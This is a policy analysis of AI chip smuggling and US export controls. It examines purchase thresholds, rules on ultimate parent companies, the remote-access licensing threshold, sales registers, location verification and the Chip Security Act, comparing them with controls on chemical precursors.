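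Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if smugglers hid the goods from Malaysian customs but had no need to hide them from Chinese customs. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Still, the $3.2 billion gap could have some of the same innocent causes as the mismatches in chemical trade, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains restricted chips.

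### Split purchases or large fronts

Grouping Epoch's 12 cases by size shows how concentrated the known volume is.

| Size of case | Cases | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips or more | 2 | 130,000 | 252,000 | 89% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 chips | 7 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 10% |
| Under 1,000 chips | 3 | 466 | 147 | Under 0.1% |

Neither of the two largest cases, Company-1 and Megaspeed, has been proved. Leaving out Megaspeed and counting only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China in those few weeks of 2025 lowers the large-front share to about half. Most of the rest still comes from cases of more than 1,000 chips, so the known volume gives very little support to the idea that small split purchases are the main route.

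Undetected smuggling could look different from the known cases, since a $2.5 billion customer attracts more attention than a buyer of 400 chips. Epoch's median estimate implies roughly 309,000 smuggled chips beyond those in its list. Supplying them would take about 770 cases the size of the Florida one, or four the size of Company-1. Medium-sized buyers may be the most likely source, because they make up most of the known cases and are easier to miss than a buyer as large as Company-1.

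Organisers of cold-tablet rings combine many small purchases, whereas the largest alleged chip schemes bought in bulk, and dealers could then divide up the supply. Reporters have found dozens of dealers in China selling chips in small lots, but those chips were not necessarily bought abroad in small amounts. A dealer with 200 chips may have got them from a front company that bought 20,000.

A rule that adds up purchases across companies and sellers would help against hidden networks of small buyers and make it harder for large smugglers to switch to using such networks. Against a large front company, the seller or the government has to examine that one customer closely, including who owns it, whether its data centre has enough power for the machines it ordered, and whether those machines are still there and working.

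## Rules that add up chip purchases and computing power

A buyer who can get a few hundred chips without a licence, but not a few thousand, has a reason to place several small orders under different names. The US government created this incentive in January 2025, when it exempted small purchases from a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips. Its later rules mostly avoid such exemptions, or add up something other than purchases, such as the computing power that a data centre rents out.

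### The small-order exception

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. It created several **licence exceptions**, which let companies export without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions. One of these, the low-processing-performance exception, allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year. BIS set this limit well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

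The TPP of an order is the sum of the TPP of its chips. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 that puts a chip in BIS's top class. Under the annual limit, one buyer could get 1,699 H100s. The number of buyers a hidden customer would need is the total wanted divided by each buyer's limit, rounded up, as with cold tablets.

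| H100s wanted in a year | Total TPP | Buyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,699 | 26.9 million | 1 |
| 1,776 (the Hao Global case) | 28.1 million | 2 |
| 10,000 | 158.3 million | 6 |
| 50,000 | 791.6 million | 30 |

BIS had blocked some simpler ways to split an order. The limit covered everything a buyer received from all exporters, so the buyer could not get a new allowance by switching sellers, as a customer of American chemical distributors can. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that it would stay within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

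With all the certificates in one place, BIS could have kept a running total for each buyer, much as NPLEx does for cold tablets. But NPLEx checks the total before the sale, whereas BIS might have received the certificate a month after the chips shipped. Until then, the exporter had to rely on the buyer's own account of what it had bought from other exporters.

The limit applied to each "individual ultimate consignee", which BIS defined as the entity that owned the chips. If a company divided its order among six subsidiaries, each was arguably a separate owner with its own allowance. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS did add up chips across a corporate family. A company approved to build data centres around the world could put no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country outside a list of close allies, and that calculation included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries.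 BIS's description of the small-order exception has no similar wording.

Counting purchases by calendar year was another weakness. A company could buy 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January, so three companies instead of six could collect 10,000 within a few weeks. A rolling 12-month total would have prevented this.

Nobody found out how well the exception worked. Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

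Chip companies had opposed the whole rule. Their trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had written it without formally consulting industry and had calibrated it poorly. The association also rejected BIS's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. SIA's members profit from selling chips, but the rule's caps give their complaint some support. For sales under ordinary licences, the rule limited most countries to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more than twice as many chips. But a company that passed a security review could install up to 5.1 billion TPP in one country by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.

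### The company at the top

Buyers gain nothing by splitting an order if they need a licence for even one chip. Since 17 November 2023, US rules have required a licence to export any quantity of advanced chips to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the buyer's **ultimate parent**, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered there. An earlier BIS text of the regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the requirement by dividing an order among foreign subsidiaries, provided the seller knows who owns them.

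The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

Some data centres may already have received chips without the necessary licence. They can keep using the chips until BIS gives further notice, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* by the international law firm Hogan Lovells. This avoids shutting down working data centres over a misunderstanding, but some of those chips may belong to companies that could not have obtained a licence.

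### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also avoid the licence requirement by renting computing power through the cloud. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing this service was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

*Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to A100s through third parties. More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies. Renting lets a company use the same chips it could not buy by changing only the contract, whereas drug makers who substitute an ingredient often have to change how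 they make the drug.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS's rule of November 2026 instead regulates the chips that go to a data centre, based on who will rent them.

### The 12-million threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment controls. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

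Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP. It takes 758 H100s to pass that level, or about 95 servers with eight chips each.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold applies to how much computing power customers can use at once, not over a year. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers, close to the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that an AI model may pose systemic risks. A Chinese company can therefore do substantial work below the threshold, though the largest AI models take far more computation.

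The sender needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. US export law defines this to include awareness that the use is highly probable, so a sender can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the question. Chip exporters and data centres must also check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre starts renting above the threshold to these companies after it has the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will consider applications case by case.

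American export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. That exemption doesn't apply here, so a buyer cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign company build the chips into a server.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show their users, because it considers them less of a threat. But chips that run recommender systems can later be used to train language models. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations, the data centre's operator must either trust the company's description or find a way to check what the chips are doing.

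### One customer, several sites

BIS also counts linked data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and keep every building below the threshold.

Suppose a Chinese group has three foreign subsidiaries, X, Y and Z, which rent H100s at three sites, A, B and C. One operator runs A and B as linked data centres. Another runs C, which is not linked to either.

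| | X | Y | Z | Total H100s | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 | 7.9 million |
| Site B | 200 | 0 | 250 | 450 | 7.1 million |
| A and B together | 500 | 200 | 250 | 950 | 15.0 million |
| Site C | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 6.3 million |

Sites A and B are each below the threshold, but together they give the group 15 million TPP. If the three subsidiaries count as one customer, anyone who knowingly sends chips for this purpose needs a licence. If they count as separate customers, the largest is X, with 7.9 million TPP, and nobody needs a licence. Site C stays below the threshold either way, although the group rents 1,350 chips in all.

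BIS's explanation of the rule supports both readings. It refers in one place to providing computing power to "an entity" with an ultimate parent in one of these countries, and elsewhere to "companies". Adding the subsidiaries together fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a group could get a new allowance by registering another subsidiary.

But the plural could also cover unrelated customers. If an unrelated Chinese company rented another 400 H100s at site C, the site would provide 12.7 million TPP to Chinese companies. The operator might then need a licence even though neither customer came close to the threshold alone.

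The definition of linked sites also raises questions. Almost any two data centres can exchange data over the internet, so the test presumably depends on whether they work as a single system. A customer could rent from two operators and link the sites with its own software, without either operator knowing about the other. Short rentals are also difficult, because a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon briefly has access to 15.8 million TPP but uses very little computing power over the year.

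Morrison Foerster thinks the threshold and how BIS adds up sites are key issues for companies to raise in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from these countries separate from the rest.

Cold tablets bought from ten pharmacies are as useful as the same number bought from one, but splitting chips across sites makes it harder to train a large model. The chips have to exchange data constantly, which is much harder between sites without fast connections. The work of running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can answer different users. The threshold therefore probably limits training more than it limits running models, even though BIS wants to restrict both.

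### Five countries with no small-order exemption

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Shipments to many other countries, including those under arms embargoes, already required a licence. The new requirement does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the seller files certain reports.

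Small orders are not exempt from licensing. If ten Malaysian companies each order 100 H100s, all ten orders need licences, so splitting a purchase adds paperwork without avoiding the licence requirement.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed several licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one for manufacturing. As BIS wrote it in 2025, this exception lets private companies outside arms-embargoed countries and Macau receive chips without a licence if the purpose is to develop, produce or store them, but not to train models. The company must keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility, and update them at least every six months.

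The manufacturing exception keeps server factories supplied, but a front company might use it by claiming to run a warehouse. To detect this, an inspector would need to compare the company's records with the chips on its shelves. Two older exceptions are less of a concern, because BIS's 2025 rule excluded data-centre chips in the top performance class from both.

The exclusion for American companies creates another risk. Some of the alleged smuggling cases involve buyers in Florida and California, so a company with an American headquarters may still divert chips. A front company could also move to a country that the licence requirement doesn't cover. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but smugglers may have received many chips by then, much as drug makers can use a new precursor until officials list it.

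### A cap on sales to China

A rule from January 2026 allows BIS to approve some sales of H200-class chips to China. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory and about the same TPP. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what customers receive for use in the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the cap in aggregate TPP:

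TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for use in the United States.

Chips of the same model have the same TPP, so for a single model the cap effectively limits the number of chips. If American customers receive 200,000 H200s, up to 100,000 can go to China and Macau, with a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion.

The cap applies to total sales of a product, so Chinese buyers cannot get around it by splitting their orders. A chip company also cannot raise the total it may sell to China by spreading its sales across several products, because half of each product's American sales still adds up to half of all its American sales.

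The American sales figure is easier to manipulate. Suppose a front company in the United States bought 10,000 H200s and smuggled them to China. Unless somebody noticed, the sale would count as American use and raise the legal limit for China by another 5,000 chips.

The cap also doesn't control who in China receives the chips, so BIS attached other conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, another law firm's guide, explains that an exporter must describe how its customer will prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also list any intended cloud users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have a headquarters or ultimate parent there. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

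The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales make enforcement harder and give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. Legal sales might reduce demand for smuggled chips, but a restricted military buyer would still need an intermediary.

### Hidden owners and unconnected fronts

The table compares how the rules would work if a Chinese customer hid its ownership, used several front companies with no visible connection, or rented chips openly.

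| Rule | Hidden ownership | Unconnected fronts | Open rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception (never enforced) | Buyer could qualify by deceiving the seller | Each front had its own limit | Limit counted purchases, not rentals |
| Ultimate-parent requirement | Seller may not know that a licence is needed | Same problem for each front | Does not cover renting by itself |
| 12-million threshold | Customer's use may not count | Operator may not add them together | Covered above the threshold, except for recommenders |
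| Five-country licence | Non-American buyer still needs a licence | Each non-American front needs a licence | Officials can consider it when they review the application |
| H200 cap | Does not change the total | Does not change the total | Exporter must list intended remote users from certain countries |

Rules based on the ultimate parent are the most vulnerable to false ownership. Suppose a Chinese company pays a businessman in another country to set up a company there and buy chips on the Chinese company's behalf. He owns the new company, so it has no Chinese parent, and even an accurate ownership register would not reveal the customer. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to look for signs of control as well as ownership, which could include unusual payments or instructions from China. But the people running the front company have good reason to hide that evidence.

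If six businessmen did the same, neither the ultimate-parent requirement nor the 12-million threshold would clearly connect their companies. The rules resemble the bank test for shared control more than the criminal law on shared purpose. The licence requirement for the five countries works better, because each company has to apply before it receives any chips. Officials can still be deceived, but they would see all six applications and may notice similarities even if the companies bought from different sellers, while each seller might see only one application.

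Industry has reason to complain about the uncertainty. A data-centre operator has 90 days to get a licence for its existing customers, but the comment period on how to count those customers runs for the first 61 days. Morrison Foerster also writes that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements to rent chips to Chinese companies were legal. An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions could fairly object if the agency now treated those arrangements as violations.

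The cost of checking large customers is a weaker objection. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 758 H100s all year would pay about $13 million, so the operator can afford to investigate who owns and controls it. Tracing the ownership of hundreds of small customers would be more of a burden, but the operator may have to do at least some of it, because several of them could belong to the same group.

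## Applying chemical-style records, notices and inspections to chips

Limits on chip sales and rentals depend on knowing who has the chips, but BIS often doesn't know after the first export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to find out where chips end up. Chemical regulators deal with the same problem through sales records, notices, declarations and inspections, some of which would work better for chips than for chemicals.

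### Counting chips instead of weighing drums

Officials measure thiodiglycol by weight. Drums of it look alike, and once a factory has turned the chemical into resin, inspectors have little to check except the factory's records. Chips, by contrast, are separate objects with serial numbers. A few companies design nearly all of them, and data centres use them for years. An inspector who looks for 500 chips two years after delivery should be able to tell whether they are still there.

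Chip records can therefore be much more precise. The OPCW ignores gaps of up to 30 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical, but a chip register could show that a specific processor was missing. Counting chips would also avoid disputes over concentration limits and units such as litres and kilograms.

Each diversion also matters more with chips because a diverted chip can train models and change hands for years, whereas a drug maker uses up a diverted drum of precursor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out that having employees follow sealed crates from the factory is expensive, and that millions of chips are hard to account for at every stage. Smugglers have also copied printed serial numbers, so a register needs a way to check the working chip as well as its label.

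### A shared register of sales

NPLEx can enforce a purchase limit because every linked pharmacy sends its sales to one database. A chip register would record each chip's serial number and computing power, the seller, the buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent company and the address where the chip will run. It would then total each corporate group's purchases from all sellers. BIS is the obvious agency to keep the register, since rival sellers would not want to show one another their orders.

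CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed much of this. It argued that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so the records would cover resales too.

Companies now hold some of the most detailed records. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, its tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also now requires neoclouds, the cloud companies that rent out its chips, to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them. But Nvidia's records do not cover other designers' chips.

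A register would stop a company from buying under its own name from five sellers, but it would not automatically add up purchases by front companies. As with the licence applications for the five countries, officials could at least search the records for buyers that share a director or an address. These searches should produce fewer false alarms than searches of cold tablet sales, because far fewer people buy 400 AI chips than buy cold tablets.

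Dealers in China would not register their sales, but the chips would still be registered to their last lawful owner, and BIS could ask that owner where they were.

### Notice to the importing government

A chip exporter's government could also send the importing government a notice before shipment, as exporting countries do for drug precursors through PEN Online. The notice would list the buyer, its owners, the number of chips and the installation address. Local officials can often check facts that an American seller can't, such as whether the building exists and has a suitable power connection.

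Malaysia would be a good place to try this. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) praised Malaysian officials for starting to crack down on diversion, and cited a report that the country would require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. Cotton asked the department to help Malaysia find out who really owns its new data-centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features, which would give exporters a commercial reason to accept tracking. BIS now requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, so it could pass on details from the application at little extra cost to the exporter.

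The main weakness of PEN Online is that exporting governments can treat an importing government's silence as consent. For chips, they could require explicit approval, because a buyer spending $120 million on servers can wait for it. A harder problem is that the importing government may not want to object. Members of the 1988 convention have agreed to prevent the diversion of the same chemicals, but no similar treaty covers chips. A country that wants data centres may willingly approve a suspicious buyer.

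Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities hid tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. This method works only for shipments that officials already suspect.

### Declarations from sender and recipient

The OPCW compares yearly national totals, which would be a poor model for chips. It would be better for both companies to declare every transfer, including those within a country. For example, if a server maker in Taiwan sent 2,000 chips to a distributor in Malaysia, which sold them to two local data centres, the server maker and the distributor would both declare the shipment, and the distributor and each data centre would both declare their sale.

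| Transfer | Sender declares | Recipient declares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker to distributor | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Distributor to data centre A | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Distributor to data centre B | 800 | 300 | 500 |

The national totals match, since Taiwan and Malaysia both report 2,000 chips. The company declarations show that 500 of them disappeared between the distributor and data centre B, and the serial numbers identify which ones. If one later turned up for sale in Shenzhen, investigators would know to start with the distributor and data centre B.

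The notices that CNAS proposed would supply the sender's half of these records. BIS would still need a way to make foreign recipients file theirs, perhaps as a condition of the export licence. Even then, comparing the two would reveal only chips that went missing on the way. Company-1, the buyer in the dummy-server case, allegedly took delivery of its servers and then sent them on, so the two declarations would have matched.

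### Suspicious orders

A chemical distributor must report a suspicious order to the DEA. For chips, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells sellers what to look for, but it does not require them to report what they find. A seller may not proceed with a sale if it knows a violation is about to occur, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. But it can turn a buyer away without telling anyone, and the buyer can then try another seller.

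The guidance, issued in May 2025, lists 11 warning signs. One is that the customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and another is that its purchases rose significantly afterwards.

Five more concern addresses and lines of business:

- a home address, with no other site given, for more chips than one person would use
- little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the customer's website
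- a recipient, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, whose business would not normally need many chips
- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a company or person on a US government blacklist
- an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company

Another sign is that the seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the ultimate parent company is based. A purchaser's address in a country to which chip exports require a licence is also a sign. The last two signs are a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers, and a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China.

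The history signs are weak because so many honest AI companies have started or grown since 2022. As an invented example, suppose a seller has 1,000 customers, including 20 fronts. If all 20 fronts and 600 honest customers show a history sign, about 3 per cent of the customers flagged are fronts. If 10 fronts and 10 honest customers cannot show that they have enough power, half of the customers flagged by this power test are fronts. The power test also fits the allegations against Company-1.

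BIS also recommends seven checks, mainly for new customers. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The seller should also explain the licence rules to the customer and obtain a certificate naming the end user, the end use and everyone else in the deal. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. A visit or an independent audit should preferably support this confirmation. The seller should apply extra scrutiny to any data centre able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced chips.

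The extra scrutiny that BIS recommended in 2025 starts at ten megawatts, which would run roughly 7,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. The rental threshold in the November 2026 rule is only 758 H100s, so a data centre could exceed it several times over and still be too small for that scrutiny.

A reporting duty like the DEA's would let BIS warn other sellers about a buyer that one of them had refused. It would help less when a seller's own staff are involved, as prosecutors allege in the dummy-server case. CNAS suggests addressing that problem by paying whistleblowers, as American securities regulators do. Those regulators can pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty. The same share of a $200 million chip-smuggling fine would be $20 million to $60 million, which might well exceed what a front company could offer an employee to keep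 quiet.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks after the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Exported advanced chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or a physical check. One option is a periodic audit or inventory at the end user's approved site. *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists two other options, company attestations and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, and a single mechanism would satisfy the bill. Attestations are the weakest option because a front company would sign a false one.

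The committee's text allows more time than the version of May 2025.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

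If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be until December 2030. The first deadline looks achievable, because Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year.

The reporting rule is the most promising part of the bill. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and was not fixed within a reasonable time, BIS would have to receive a report. Silence would therefore count as a warning, the opposite of how most exporting governments treat it in PEN Online. The bill would also let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which could become the sales register described above. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory. Without it, officials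 would struggle to tell which chips should be reporting.

A move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill was under way by July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval needed to add the three bills, including the Chip Security Act, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from the committee's.

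### What location checks can detect

Researchers at CSET compared five ways to establish where a chip is: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and using geolocation. As Tavenner reports, they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation, **ping-based location verification**, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

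In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within about 400 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply over fibre from a chip in Shenzhen. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so they could not make the Shenzhen chip appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. Non-working replicas, like those in the dummy-server case, would not reply at all.

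CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same town. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would therefore not catch a barred company that rents chips through a front.

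To compare costs, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, though this result depends on the assumptions behind the scenarios. The researchers still recommend physical inspections as a follow-up, which makes sense because officials can learn from a failed ping which site to visit, but not what happened there. They also think location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, though nobody can know how much.

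### Announced and random visits

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrive. The dummy-server case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with replicas. OPCW inspectors give a Schedule 2 plant as little as 48 hours' notice.

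Inspectors should also choose the machines they test at random. If a share *m* of the servers at a large site are fake, and inspectors switch on *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − m)^k.

| Share of servers that are fake | 5 tested | 20 tested | 60 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |

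A small team could therefore expose a large diversion in an afternoon, provided it chose the machines itself.

Random timing matters because chips last so long. Suppose inspectors visit each site once every five years on a fixed schedule. A company could pass its inspection, sell the chips the next day and have five years before the next visit. With a one-in-five chance of a visit each year, the company would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one visit in the next five years, and the chips would still be missing when the inspectors came. Scheduled visits are easier to arrange and are good enough for checking a building's power supply, but they are much less useful for checking whether a customer still has its chips.

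### Industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (*MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). He says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

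Other evidence supports him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a prototype that locates an H100 by ping, which a small team built in a few weeks using existing software. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that only deploying the technology can provide that proof.

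On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a description of this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days later, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports, Nvidia's chief executive told senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. These changes make it hard to argue that tracking is impossible or unnecessary, but Nvidia has given no start date, and its requirement does not cover neoclouds in the United States, where some of the alleged smugglers bought their chips.

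Cost is a weak objection for equipment this expensive. The $120 million order for about 2,400 chips comes to $50,000 per chip. If inspecting that site cost $100,000, it would add about $42 per chip, or less than 0.1 per cent. The government's capacity is a tighter limit, because more reports will not help much if BIS lacks the staff to read them. CNAS put BIS's 2025 budget at $191 million, and compared its enforcement spending of about $55 million with estimated profits of $140 million from just three reported smuggling cases.

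Companies have a better case on trade secrets, because a register would show who was building what and where. BIS already keeps chemical companies' names out of the national totals it sends to the OPCW, and it could protect chip buyers similarly. Nvidia's demand for customer lists also weakens the objection, since neoclouds must now give this information to a supplier with commercial interests of its own. The risk is greater if BIS shares the details with importing governments, some of which may own or favour a competitor.

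It is unclear whether tracking would reduce American companies' sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether it would preserve foreign customers' trust, and Beijing has denounced the wider set of measures as a threat to supply chains. The CAIS Action Fund argues that sales could grow, because BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. That is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where nearly every order now needs a licence, but only if BIS relaxes the licence rules in return.

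Foreign governments would also have to cooperate. OPCW inspectors have a treaty right to enter a plant, but American officials have no equivalent right in a Malaysian data centre. Sellers can partly address this by making audits and location checks a condition of sale, as Nvidia is doing with Fleet Intelligence. A contract would not help against a company that had already sold the chips and closed, so governments would still need to help find the people behind it.

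The security risk depends on what the tracking software can do. A hacker who broke into a system that only times replies might learn roughly where the chips were, which could be sensitive for some customers. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would make stolen chips much less useful, but a fault in the licensing system or an attack on it could shut down honest customers' chips. A foreign government might also reasonably hesitate to have its hospitals or banks rely on chips that the US government could switch off.
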